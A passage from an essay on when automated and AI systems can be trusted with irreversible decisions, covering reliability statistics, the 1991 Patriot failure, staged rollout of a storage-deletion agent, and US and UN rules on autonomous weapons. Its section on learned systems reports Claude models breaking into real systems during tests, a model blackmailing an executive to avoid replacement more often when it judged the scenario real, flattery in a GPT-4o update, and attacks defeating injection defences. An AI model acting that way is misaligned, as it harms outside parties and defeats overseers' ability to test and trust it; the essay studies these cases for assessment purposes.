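For the storage volume that costs 200 to delete wrongly and 10 to keep needlessly, 63 proposals without a mistake would be enough evidence. If a wrong deletion cost a million, the company would need about 300,000 proposals without a mistake. In either case, it would know only that acting on the proposals is better than never acting on them.

### Failure rates too low to test

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that protect people from hazards such as industrial machinery. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of permitted failure rates. The table gives the upper end of each band and the failure-free record needed, under the rule of three, to show that a system's failure rate is below it.

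| Level | Function needed at most once a year: fails less than once in | Clean trials | Function in frequent or constant use: fails less than once in | Clean running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 demands | 30 | 100,000 hours | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 100 demands | 300 | 1 million hours | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 demands | 3,000 | 10 million hours | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 demands | 30,000 | 100 million hours | 34,000 years |

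Testing one machine for 34,000 years is impractical. The bands apply to a whole safety function, including its hardware. For software, the standard mainly sets development methods that get stricter with each level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

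A buyer should ask which kind of error a quoted reliability level covers. A failure "on demand" is a failure to act when needed, such as an emergency valve that stays open when it should close. A ship's anti-missile gun can also fire at a friendly aircraft at any time, even when no missile is coming, so it needs a separate limit on how often it fires wrongly.

Enough evidence of reliability is hardest to gather for systems whose failure would be catastrophic. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy until it failed once would take an average of 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would take 114 years, and one failure would still give a very uncertain estimate of the failure rate.

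Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed its first six bugs. If that rate of improvement continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years.

Slow decisions are a partial exception. If a system gets one input a day and testers can run each case in a tenth of a second, the same calculation gives 1.3 years of testing. With one input a month, it gives 16 days. Running the tests might therefore take little time for an AI system that makes a few grave decisions a year. But Butler and Finelli point out that somebody also has to determine whether each answer was right, which can take much longer than producing it. Someone would also have to write hundreds of millions of realistic cases.

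Letting versions of a program written by separate teams vote doesn't avoid the problem either, because voting helps only if the versions' errors are independent, as with relays. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that coincident failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that a single system is reliable.

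According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), if all we know about a system is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is only about 50%. Combining tests with other kinds of evidence justifies more confidence, but not enough for the most demanding requirements.

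### Other grounds for confidence

Engineers nevertheless fly aircraft and run chemical plants, and they rely on more than test records. Keeping a program's logic simple helps most. If a program has only 200 possible combinations of input, engineers can check them all and don't need statistics. For somewhat larger programs, mathematical analysis can prove that a certain output never occurs.

A simple program can also guard a complicated one. Suppose a learned system proposes a forbidden deletion in one case in 1,000, and a short written program blocks forbidden deletions. If the engineers who analysed the short program are 99% sure it has no faults, the chance of a forbidden deletion getting through is about one in 100,000, even assuming a faulty blocker blocks nothing. The 99% is a judgment, and the program can block only the deletions that its list identifies as forbidden.

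Devices in service can accumulate more operating hours than any laboratory test. If 2,000 identical devices have run for ten years without a dangerous failure, the upper bound on the dangerous failure rate is one in about 6,700 years of running. That bound is valid only if the devices all ran the same version, worked in conditions like the buyer's, and had owners who would have noticed a failure. Service records can also reveal poor reliability, as they did for relays, which act wrongly in about 4 to 6% of their operations.

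If an engineer changes one function and can show that nothing else depends on it, the earlier evidence of reliability still counts for the rest of the system. Knight Capital did not check for such dependencies when it moved its counter in 2005.

Bishop argues in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that software can be safe enough without an extremely low failure rate if something outside it usually prevents an accident and engineers correct each fault once it appears. A lot of ordinary software becomes tolerable this way. The argument is less reassuring for irreversible decisions, because often nothing prevents a failure from causing harm, and engineers correct the fault only after the harm is done.

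### Dhahran, 25 February 1991

During the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track a Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, traced the failure to how the battery's computer calculated time.

The computer's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the computer cut it off after 24 digits. The resulting error was about a ten-millionth of a second per count. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the time was wrong by about a third of a second.

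The radar predicted a missile's next position from that time and searched only there. According to GAO, the search area had shifted by 55 metres after 8 hours of running, 137 metres after 20 and 687 metres after 100. A Scud would be outside the search area after about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The Army had never used the Patriot against Scuds and hadn't expected a battery to run continuously for long. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data showed some loss of accuracy after eight hours, according to GAO. The Army corrected the software, but the new version reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. A message to Patriot users had warned about "very long run times" without saying how long. Restarting the computer, which took a minute or two, would have reset the clock.

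Suppose testers had run 3,000 engagements, each within an hour of switching the Patriot battery on, and all had succeeded. The rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.1%, but only for the first hour of operation. Another 30,000 tests of the same kind would have made the figure about ten times lower but no more relevant to Dhahran, where the battery had been running for about 100 hours. A reliability figure should therefore state the operating conditions it covers. A crew could have acted on a figure such as "less than 0.1% within eight hours of a restart".

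### Why a learned system's record wears out faster

Engineers could explain the Dhahran failure exactly, and in principle someone reading the code could have found the error beforehand. Buyers of a learned system depend more on tests, and for several reasons test results are an imperfect guide to how the system will perform in use.

The situations an AI meets in use may differ from those in its tests, and even the testers may be wrong about what they are testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet, so attacks that would have been part of the task in a simulation were real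 break-ins. The models also ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products, so the incidents don't measure how often those products would do the same.

Updates are a more routine problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, after its own tests and a small user trial had looked good. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update because the model had become too flattering. The earlier version's record, however long, could not have revealed this. Unless a developer can show what an update left unchanged, it has to start counting clean trials again from zero.

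The rule of three also fails against adversaries, because they don't choose inputs at random. If a system fails on one input in 10,000, an attacker who tries 10,000 random inputs has a 63% chance of finding a failure. The attacker can then reuse that input, so the failure rate for their victims is close to 100%. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against malicious instructions to language models, and got through most of them more than 90% of the time. The original tests of most of these defences had found success rates near zero, but they used weaker attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

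A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it wrote that this was a test. If the model recognised nine tests in ten, testers would measure a blackmail rate of about 11%, a fifth of what they should expect in real use. The scenario was contrived and the runs were sorted by what the model wrote, so something else may explain part of the gap. But more trials would not remove this kind of error, because each trial has the same flaw.

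The concern applies to newer models too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that the model's awareness of being evaluated might weaken the company's assessment of it.

### What outside assessors could rule out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what a developer offers when it can't offer a failure rate. One of its main subjects is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report states a series of claims as verbal probabilities. For example, it calls severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally and has escaped notice "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this claim on experience with earlier models, deliberately flawed training runs, the way it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It lists as one limitation that its models may recognise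 tests more often than it believes.

In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models of July 2026 was low. They agreed mainly because those models had limited capabilities, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them trustworthy. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if one existed.

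A buyer should care why a model was judged safe. Evidence that it is safe because it can't do much harm stops applying when a more capable model replaces it. Some of the evidence that a model reliably does what its developer intends might still apply to its replacement, but there seems to be very little such evidence so far. The review came 97 days after the date the company's report covers, which is a long time in an industry that updates its models so often.

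The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. METR got much more access for a later assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check them against that evidence.

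With more access, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Better access can't fix everything because, as Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. She thinks it is premature to talk of auditing until companies make claims that an auditor could verify. That is a fair reason not to treat a favourable review as a certificate, but a review can still show a buyer which part of a company's argument its conclusion most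 depends on.

### Introducing the system in stages

A company that wants to delegate a narrow decision, such as letting an agent delete unused storage volumes, can collect evidence about that one task. This puts it in a better position than someone assessing every possible misuse of a model.

The company can start by recording what the agent would delete while employees keep making the decisions. The employees shouldn't see the agent's proposals, because they may start to follow them. When the agent and an employee disagree, someone who doesn't know which answer came from the agent reviews the case. A sample of the agreements also needs checking, since both can be wrong. At 50 proposals a day, 60 days without a wrong proposal would give 3,000 error-free trials and an upper bound of 0.1% on the error rate.

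This method can show how often the agent's proposals are wrong on the company's real work, and which volumes it should have proposed deleting but didn't. It can't show what happens when the agent acts, because nothing has been deleted yet. For a ship's gun, the same method would record many friendly aircraft and perhaps no missiles, so it could measure how often the gun would fire at the wrong target, but failures to fire at a missile would have to be measured in tests against target drones.

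In a narrow trial, the agent then deletes only small volumes, at most 20 a day, and the company keeps a copy of each for a month. The company can use the trial to check whether the commands do what the proposals described, whether restoring a copy works and how quickly staff can stop the agent. After 30 days without a wrong deletion, the bound for small volumes is 0.5%. The result doesn't transfer to large volumes, which other teams may use in other ways, so the company should relax one restriction at a time.

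Before going further, it writes down the limits within which the record holds: the model version, the permitted sources of information, the kinds of volume, the longest time between restarts and the number of copies running at once. A separate program should enforce these limits. They are needed to tell which conditions the evidence covers, though they are not themselves evidence of reliability.

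Logging determines whether the company will find out about failures. If staff notice only half of the wrong deletions, a record with no known errors gives a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n. According to GAO, American commanders in the Gulf War had portable recorders for their Patriot batteries but didn't use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Even a company that keeps good logs may search them badly. Anthropic's first search for its cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look, and found no further cases as serious. In most of those transcripts, the model had no chance to break into anything, so four in 481 million is not a failure rate.

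The logs also reduce the work of checking updates. The company can run the new version on 10,000 recorded cases and examine only those where its answer differs from the old version's. The two versions could still disagree on a kind of case the log doesn't contain, so the new one should also spend some time making proposals without acting on them. METR (2026) similarly prefers to assess whole companies periodically instead of once when a model is released. It tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

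Finally, the company decides what will trigger the agent's suspension, before anyone has an interest in explaining errors away. Suppose it will suspend the agent after two wrong deletions in any batch of 1,000. If the true error rate is one in 200, there is a 96% chance that the agent will be suspended in the first batch. If the agent is good, with an error rate of one in 10,000, that chance is only about 0.5%. This trigger suits errors that the company can tolerate twice. Where a single error would be a disaster, the trigger has to respond to near misses, such as a forbidden deletion that the separate program blocked. Employees must also stay in practice at deciding which volumes to delete, or the company will be reluctant to suspend the agent when the trigger is reached.

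## Settle who authorises the system and who answers for it

A rule for suspending a system is useless if nobody has the authority to enforce it, so the seventh check is who authorises the system's use and who answers for the result. Existing rules can help even a buyer not bound by them, because they show which conditions institutions were prepared to rely on.

### Human judgment in the American directive

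The Department of Defense issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This doesn't mean that a person must approve each attack, because a commander can exercise judgment earlier, when deciding where and for how long to switch the weapon on. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrects a colonel who worked on drone defences and said in 2021 that a human had to authorise the engagement. The directive doesn't ban any particular weapon but "lays out requirements", as the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters when the revision came out (Breaking Defense, 2023).

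Three officials must approve a weapon outside the exemptions before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times. The third signature comes from the head of research before development and from the head of acquisition before fielding.

These officials must verify that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for input. The design must account for risks to anything that isn't a target, and testing must be strict enough for the harm an unintended engagement could do. Lawyers must review the weapon both times. Before fielding, someone must also be monitoring for changes in its surroundings, inputs and use. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures requires a new review.

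The criteria therefore cover how closed the environment is, how clear the target is and what evidence there is. They don't include whether a person could decide as well in the time available, so a weapon could pass the review even if nobody needed to delegate the decision.

It is hard to judge how well the review works, because before the 2023 revision Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had ever triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Perhaps every autonomous weapon qualified for an exemption, or perhaps the need for six signatures discouraged people from proposing any that did not. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

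### The exemption, phrase by phrase

The exemption for supervised defences, which fits weapons such as the Phalanx gun, comes close to being a list of operating conditions:

| Words in the directive | Condition they stand for | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "Operator-supervised" | Limits on damage, since a person can end the engagement | How many seconds the operator needs |
| "materiel targets" | Target clarity and a lower cost of error | Whether people are inside or beside the target |
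| "local defense" | Environment closure | The weapon may be networked and stand elsewhere |
| "time-critical" | A decision window too short for human approval | How short the window must be |
| "saturation attacks" | Many real targets, and too many for a person to review | What happens when the attack ends |
| "installations with personnel", "platforms with onboard personnel" | A high cost of missed actions | How many lives are at risk |

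Exempt weapons still need ordinary testing, legal review and approval. Someone also has to document why the exemption applies, and commanders need the senior review before using the weapon in any way the exemption doesn't cover.

If the directive had existed in 2003, a Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably have qualified for the exemption, because it had an operator, defended people nearby, and was there to engage missiles that left very little time to decide. Yet Patriots killed three friendly aircrew that year. The exemption doesn't depend on how many friendly aircraft are in the sky or whether their identification equipment works, and "time-critical" covers a single missile on an otherwise quiet day as well as a mass attack.

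Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets. It doesn't require the attack to be time-critical or the defence to be local. If such a weapon mistakes a friendly jet for a threat, it may kill two people, whereas failing to stop a real threat would lose only a machine. If we count only lives, the action threshold is 2/(2 + 0), or 100%, so the weapon shouldn't fire if there is any chance that the target is a friendly jet. The conditions that make a ship's gun acceptable don't justify this exemption, although a drone boat may be worth some risk because losing it can endanger people later.

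### An order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The new version must fit a policy of adopting AI faster and "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It must also require that AI systems be reliable and controllable and that commanders remain accountable. The memorandum refers to the chain of command but doesn't repeat the 2023 standard of human judgment.

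It also changes who can stop a system. The government must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the forces depend on. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault after delivery could therefore warn the military but not switch the system off. The military would then clearly be responsible for leaving it on.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might respond by closing bases or airspace to American forces. An adversary would then have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego also doubted that 90 days was long enough for adequate analysis, and asked for answers to six questions by 26 June.

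The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed (2026), would put the review into law. Each approval would expire after three years, which suits weapons whose surroundings change. The bill would also allow weapons that no operator continuously monitors if the secretary finds them safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objects within 30 days. This adds the comparison missing from the directive, though with supervised weapons rather than with people deciding alone. The bill would bar AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons.

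In other respects the bill is looser than the directive. The research under secretary would do both reviews, consulting the Vice Chairman only before fielding. The exemption for supervised defence keeps the words "time-critical or saturation attacks" but drops "local defense" and the requirement that the weapon protect a place or vehicle with people in it, so a gun defending an empty depot from far away would qualify.

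The White House's deadline passed on 3 September 2026, but by early December the Pentagon had apparently not published a revision of its 2023 directive. It may have made an unpublished update, since the memorandum also ordered a classified annex.

*Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to reform the slow approval of counter-drone weapons. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start operating by October 2027. According to a second memo that Vincent reported, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation.

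### The limits drafted in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Their expert group keeps a draft on which it has found provisional agreement. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes measures that states should take to control these weapons:

- Targets: limit the types of target and use the weapons only against "military objects".
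- Duration: limit how long a weapon operates.
- Area: limit where it operates and keep it within a defined perimeter.
- Number: limit how many engagements it may carry out by itself.
- Human control: keep it under a responsible chain of command, have a person assess the legal obligations, and make sure it can be deactivated in time or can disable itself. It must not significantly change its own mission without human intervention, including by learning during use.

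The limit on the number of engagements goes beyond what the American directive requires. Like a cap on an agent's deletions, it works even when nobody has noticed that the weapon is making mistakes. But a weapon can also reach the limit in the middle of an attack.

The draft sets no numbers for these limits, so a state that gives a drone a month, a province and a thousand attacks has still limited its duration, area and engagements. The draft also recommends only that states "should" take these measures, whereas it prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, and it prohibits attacks on civilians. International law already prohibits attacking civilians with any weapon.

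The draft is firmer on responsibility. States and individuals remain accountable because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", and states must have internal procedures for investigating and reporting possible violations. Because these procedures are internal, a state may investigate itself, and the draft doesn't require it to publish anything.

Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's own count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, suggests broad support. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of the year. Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop autonomous weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots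 agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Decisions under the treaty require consensus, so either country could block an agreement.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that at about 2:00 on the final night, the text included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press reports the same outcome.

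On 21 November, the states agreed to spend two more years on the instrument, until 2028, without settling whether it will be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it a delay. A buyer can use the draft's limits as a checklist, but the states haven't accepted them as rules.

### Owners, settings, reports and penalties

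The rules for power lines and share trading leave less to the operator's discretion:

| | Line relay | Broker's trading program | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The company that owns the relay | The broker, whose chief executive certifies the controls each year | Commanders and the officials who approve the weapon |
| Binding settings | Load limits in a mandatory standard | Financial limits that the broker must set and enforce | Time, area and targets that commanders choose |
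| Reports of errors | Owners must report wrong trips, and industry bodies publish the rates | The regulator can investigate and publish its findings | The military investigates and decides what to publish |
| Penalty | Fines for breaking the standard | Fines for missing controls | Mostly discipline within the military |

(The table follows American rules.) Penalties matter most when the operator loses little from its own mistakes. Knight Capital's $12 million fine added less than 3% to a trading loss that had already nearly destroyed the firm. An air force that hits a stranger's house loses almost nothing, so a penalty would matter more there.

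An operator who bears only part of the harm from a mistake does best with a lower action threshold. In the earlier storage example, a wrong deletion costs 200 and a needless delay costs 10, so the agent should be about 95% sure before deleting. If the agent's operator bears only 10 of the 200 and customers bear the rest, the operator does best if the agent deletes once it is 50% sure. A penalty of 190 would correct this if every wrong deletion came to light. If only half did, the penalty would have to be 380. Mandatory reporting therefore lets a moderate penalty work where even a large one might otherwise be too small.

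Even when each device has a named owner, nobody is responsible for how the devices interact, as the relays did in the 2003 blackout. A regulator that can change everyone's settings solves part of this problem, though slowly. Most companies whose AI agents act on the same market or network have no such regulator.

### When people are the target

All the checks so far assume that a system could be good enough, but some critics think no operating condition could make it acceptable for a machine to choose whom to kill.

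One reason is dignity. The political theorist Elke Schwarz, in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), describes responsibility as a relation between persons, in which anyone who uses force must be able to answer to the people it affects as humans, not "datapoints". A weapon that matches a body to a stored pattern can't do this, and perhaps no human has considered that particular person either. On this view, the killing is wrong even if the target is lawful and the weapon never makes a mistake.

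The other reason is accountability. Suppose a drone mistakes a farmer's tool for a rifle and kills him. The programmers met their specification, the commander relied on a good test record, and the operator had no time to intervene. If a soldier had fired carelessly, we would know whom to blame, but here each person may have acted reasonably. Schwarz notes that years of scholarship haven't closed this "responsibility gap". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the American directive an inadequate response to such ethical and accountability concerns.

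The strongest reply to the dignity argument begins with the fact that artillery crews already kill people they never see, and few governments want to ban artillery for that reason. The people a more accurate weapon would spare also have dignity. If 1,000 strikes directed by people would kill 100 civilians and the same strikes directed by machines would kill 50, refusing to use the machines would mean 50 more civilian deaths.

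This reply is persuasive when the limits are tight. A commander who sends a drone against one trench for ten minutes makes roughly the same decision about the people in it as an artillery officer would. The comparison fails if the drone may search a whole province for a month, because it can then kill someone no person had in mind.

The reply also assumes that the number of strikes stays the same. If machines halve the civilian deaths per strike but armies go from 1,000 strikes to 3,000, civilian deaths rise from 100 to 150. Schwarz thinks we should ask whether our current actions are likely to lead to a more violent future, rather than what would make the weapons comply with the law.

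A more practical response to the accountability argument is for a state to name in advance someone who must answer for the weapon's results, much as a company answers for its relays. This works for compensation and gives that person a reason to be careful. It works less well for blame, since punishing someone who couldn't have prevented a death looks like scapegoating. After a Patriot hit the F/A-18, an Army board recommended reprimanding an officer who had seconds to intervene. It would be fairer to hold responsible whoever chose the operating conditions, because that person had time to think about them.

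No such arrangement answers the dignity argument. Anyone who accepts that argument should rule out people as targets, however good the test results are. That rule would still allow the relay, the trading halt and the Phalanx's defence against missiles. But people can be killed even when they aren't the target, as happened in Zaporizhzhia with a drone that was probably aimed at propane tanks.

### Other reasons for acceptance

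People may have accepted the older machines for reasons unrelated to their operating conditions. If so, an AI system could meet every condition without deserving, or getting, the same acceptance. To tell whether the operating conditions or something else explains the acceptance, we need cases where we would expect different outcomes under each explanation.

If familiarity drives acceptance, as Bode and Watts suggest, we would expect people to keep accepting an old machine after its operating conditions have deteriorated and to resist a new one that meets them all. The Patriot fits the prediction about old machines, since its inherited automatic mode stayed in use when the sky was crowded with friendly aircraft. The directive's exemption may also be a product of familiarity. The Phalanx had been in production for more than 30 years when the first directive appeared, so the drafters may have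 described weapons they already had. The exemption would then be weaker evidence that its conditions make a weapon acceptable. But familiarity doesn't stop people from restricting or changing a machine after it visibly fails. The Air Force restricted the Patriots once they had hit two friendly aircraft, and the exchanges rewrote their nine-year-old trading halt after it stopped the market needlessly in 1997.

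Secrecy would produce a different kind of acceptance, because people can't object to errors they never hear about. That acceptance should fall when the errors become public, even if the machine stays the same. The Pentagon has become less open about its weapons reviews. In 2019 it said clearly whether it had used the process, but in January 2023 it told campaigners that it couldn't comment on specific weapons, according to Breaking Defense. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports the same refusal. Secrecy might explain the acceptance of some weapons, but it can't explain the acceptance of relays or trading halts. Industry bodies publish how often relays trip wrongly, and everyone can see when trading stops, yet both machines remain in use.

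Acceptance may also depend on who gets hurt. Investors choose to trade under an exchange's rules, and aircrew choose a dangerous profession, though not the risk of friendly fire. Foreign civilians choose neither the weapon nor the government that uses it. If this difference matters, people will react differently to two systems with the same conditions and error rates when their mistakes harm different groups. The deaths of three allied aircrew in 2003 led to inquiries in Britain and the United States and to new limits on the Patriot. In Gaza, soldiers reportedly kept using Lavender despite its errors. This comparison is rough, because the armies and wars were different and Lavender did draw criticism abroad. Gallego's letter may also reflect this difference. The only civilians he specifically names are those of countries that host American forces, and he stresses that the United States could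 lose its bases if it harms them. But he may just have chosen the arguments most likely to persuade a defence secretary.

The last explanation is survival. Engineers and regulators withdraw machines that fail badly, so the ones still in use look safer than the whole group was. If this is right, some abandoned machines met much the same conditions as the survivors. China's trading halt of 2016 is a partial example. Its rule was as simple and its trigger as clear as the American ones, but its levels were closely spaced, so failing the check on limiting damage could also explain why it failed. The Patriot fits this explanation less well, since the Army kept it and changed the training and procedures.

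Comparing AI with only the automatic systems that have stayed in use can be very misleading. Suppose governments introduce 20 automatic systems, ten sound and ten seriously flawed. Over the years they withdraw eight of the flawed systems and, by mistake, one of the sound ones. Nine of the remaining 11, or 82%, are sound. A new system from the same designers would have only a 50% chance of being sound, because it hasn't been through the same screening.

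## Judge current proposals for AI delegation

A new AI system hasn't had the years of use in which people find and withdraw bad machines, so a buyer has little besides the seven checks to judge it by. Five proposals need judging now: automatic defence of a fixed site against drones, AI in nuclear warning and launch, AI that selects people to attack, AI control of power networks, and software agents that may delete, pay or publish by themselves. Most already exist in partial form, with a person making the final decision.

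### Counter-drone defence of a fixed site

*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a US Department of Defense memorandum of 28 September, which aims to speed up drone defences at military bases, critical infrastructure and other sites in the United States. The memorandum mostly concerns paperwork, such as that for radio frequencies, safety reviews and software clearance. Clearing the software of tested systems should take days or weeks instead of months. None of the changes Vincent lists permits a weapon to fire by itself.

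Some of the hardware is old, such as the land-based version of the Phalanx, which has protected bases from rockets and mortar shells since the Iraq war. Other defences jam a drone's radio link or send up a small interceptor. AI would mainly take over sorting radar tracks and camera images into drones, birds and aircraft.

Mistakes here are usually cheap. Suppose a hostile drone would do $1 million of damage and bringing down a harmless one costs $20,000. Acting is then worthwhile if the chance that an object is hostile exceeds about 2%. If a quiet base sees two hostile drones and 5,000 harmless objects a year, and the system mistakes one harmless object in 100 for a threat, only 2 of the 52 flagged objects, or about 4%, are hostile. Acting on every flag is still worthwhile because 4% is above the threshold.

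That calculation no longer holds if one of the harmless objects is a helicopter with four people in it. The system therefore needs to recognise crewed aircraft much more reliably than hostile drones. This is the easier task, since a helicopter is larger than a small drone and often carries a transponder that broadcasts its identity. The harm also depends on what is on the ground below. The land-based Phalanx fires rounds that destroy themselves in the air, because ordinary ones would land in the surrounding town. A jammer avoids this danger but can interfere with other people's radios.

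A base can make its surroundings fairly closed by declaring a restricted zone and registering its own drones. It can't control what its neighbours do, so a new delivery service or hospital helipad outside the fence is a reason to recheck the settings.

The operator runs short of time only when several drones arrive together. A drone flying at 30 metres per second takes 90 seconds to cover 2.7 km. If an operator needs 15 seconds to check each track, the time ratio is 6 for one drone and 0.5 for twelve. The base could require approval on ordinary days and switch to supervised mode when more than six hostile tracks appear at once. It would need an equally definite rule for switching back, since the Patriots in Iraq stayed in automatic mode through a month in which nine missiles arrived.

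Harmless traffic provides plenty of test cases. A system must assess about 15,000 harmless objects without a mistake before we can be 95% confident that it wrongly flags fewer than one in 5,000. Collecting that many cases would take three years at one such base but only about five weeks across thirty. Vincent reports that a counter-drone task force will collect technical data and hazard assessments, which might make pooling practical, although a base under an airport's approach path shouldn't rely on the record of one in the desert.

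The memorandum also tells officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as an operational risk. Delay leads to missed actions, but a safety review exists largely to find mistaken ones. Officials who have to answer only for missed actions will approve too much.

This proposal does well, apart from those reservations. The system can act alone against small uncrewed objects inside the zone. Its number of shots is capped, and a separate program blocks fire at anything large enough to carry a person. The base commander can be held responsible for the settings. The Pentagon's exemption for supervised defences would fit a staffed base but not an unstaffed substation, where a missed drone may destroy only equipment and a wrong shot can still kill somebody.

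### Nuclear warning and launch

Few people openly propose that AI should launch nuclear weapons. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) came close in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, an article for the website War on the Rocks. They argued that newer missiles could leave an American president too little time to respond to an attack, and suggested an automated system with responses chosen in advance. A more modest proposal is to use AI only for warning, by having it combine satellite and radar data faster than officers can.

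Computers already detect launches and estimate where missiles will land, and officers judge whether the warning is real. The closest thing to automatic launch is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built in case an attack killed its leaders. According to most published descriptions, officers in a bunker carry out its last step.

The first check almost settles whether to delegate a nuclear launch. When a ship's gun fires at the wrong aircraft, the harm is terrible but limited to the people on board and whatever the wreckage hits. The harm from a mistaken nuclear launch depends on how the other country responds, what its allies do, and how many more strikes follow. An intercontinental missile can't be recalled in flight. Because nobody can put a maximum on the loss, F in the threshold formula has no upper limit. If a false launch would kill 100 million people and failing to launch would kill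 one million, the threshold is 99%. If the false launch would kill a billion, the threshold rises to 99.9%.

M is also smaller than it first appears, because retaliation doesn't save the people killed in the first strike. Its value lies in deterring the attack beforehand, and perhaps in destroying weapons the enemy hasn't used yet.

Nobody has fired nuclear missiles at a country with a modern warning system, so engineers can't measure what share of real attacks a system would recognise. They can simulate attacks, but only the kinds they expect, and an enemy has good reason to attack in a way they don't expect.

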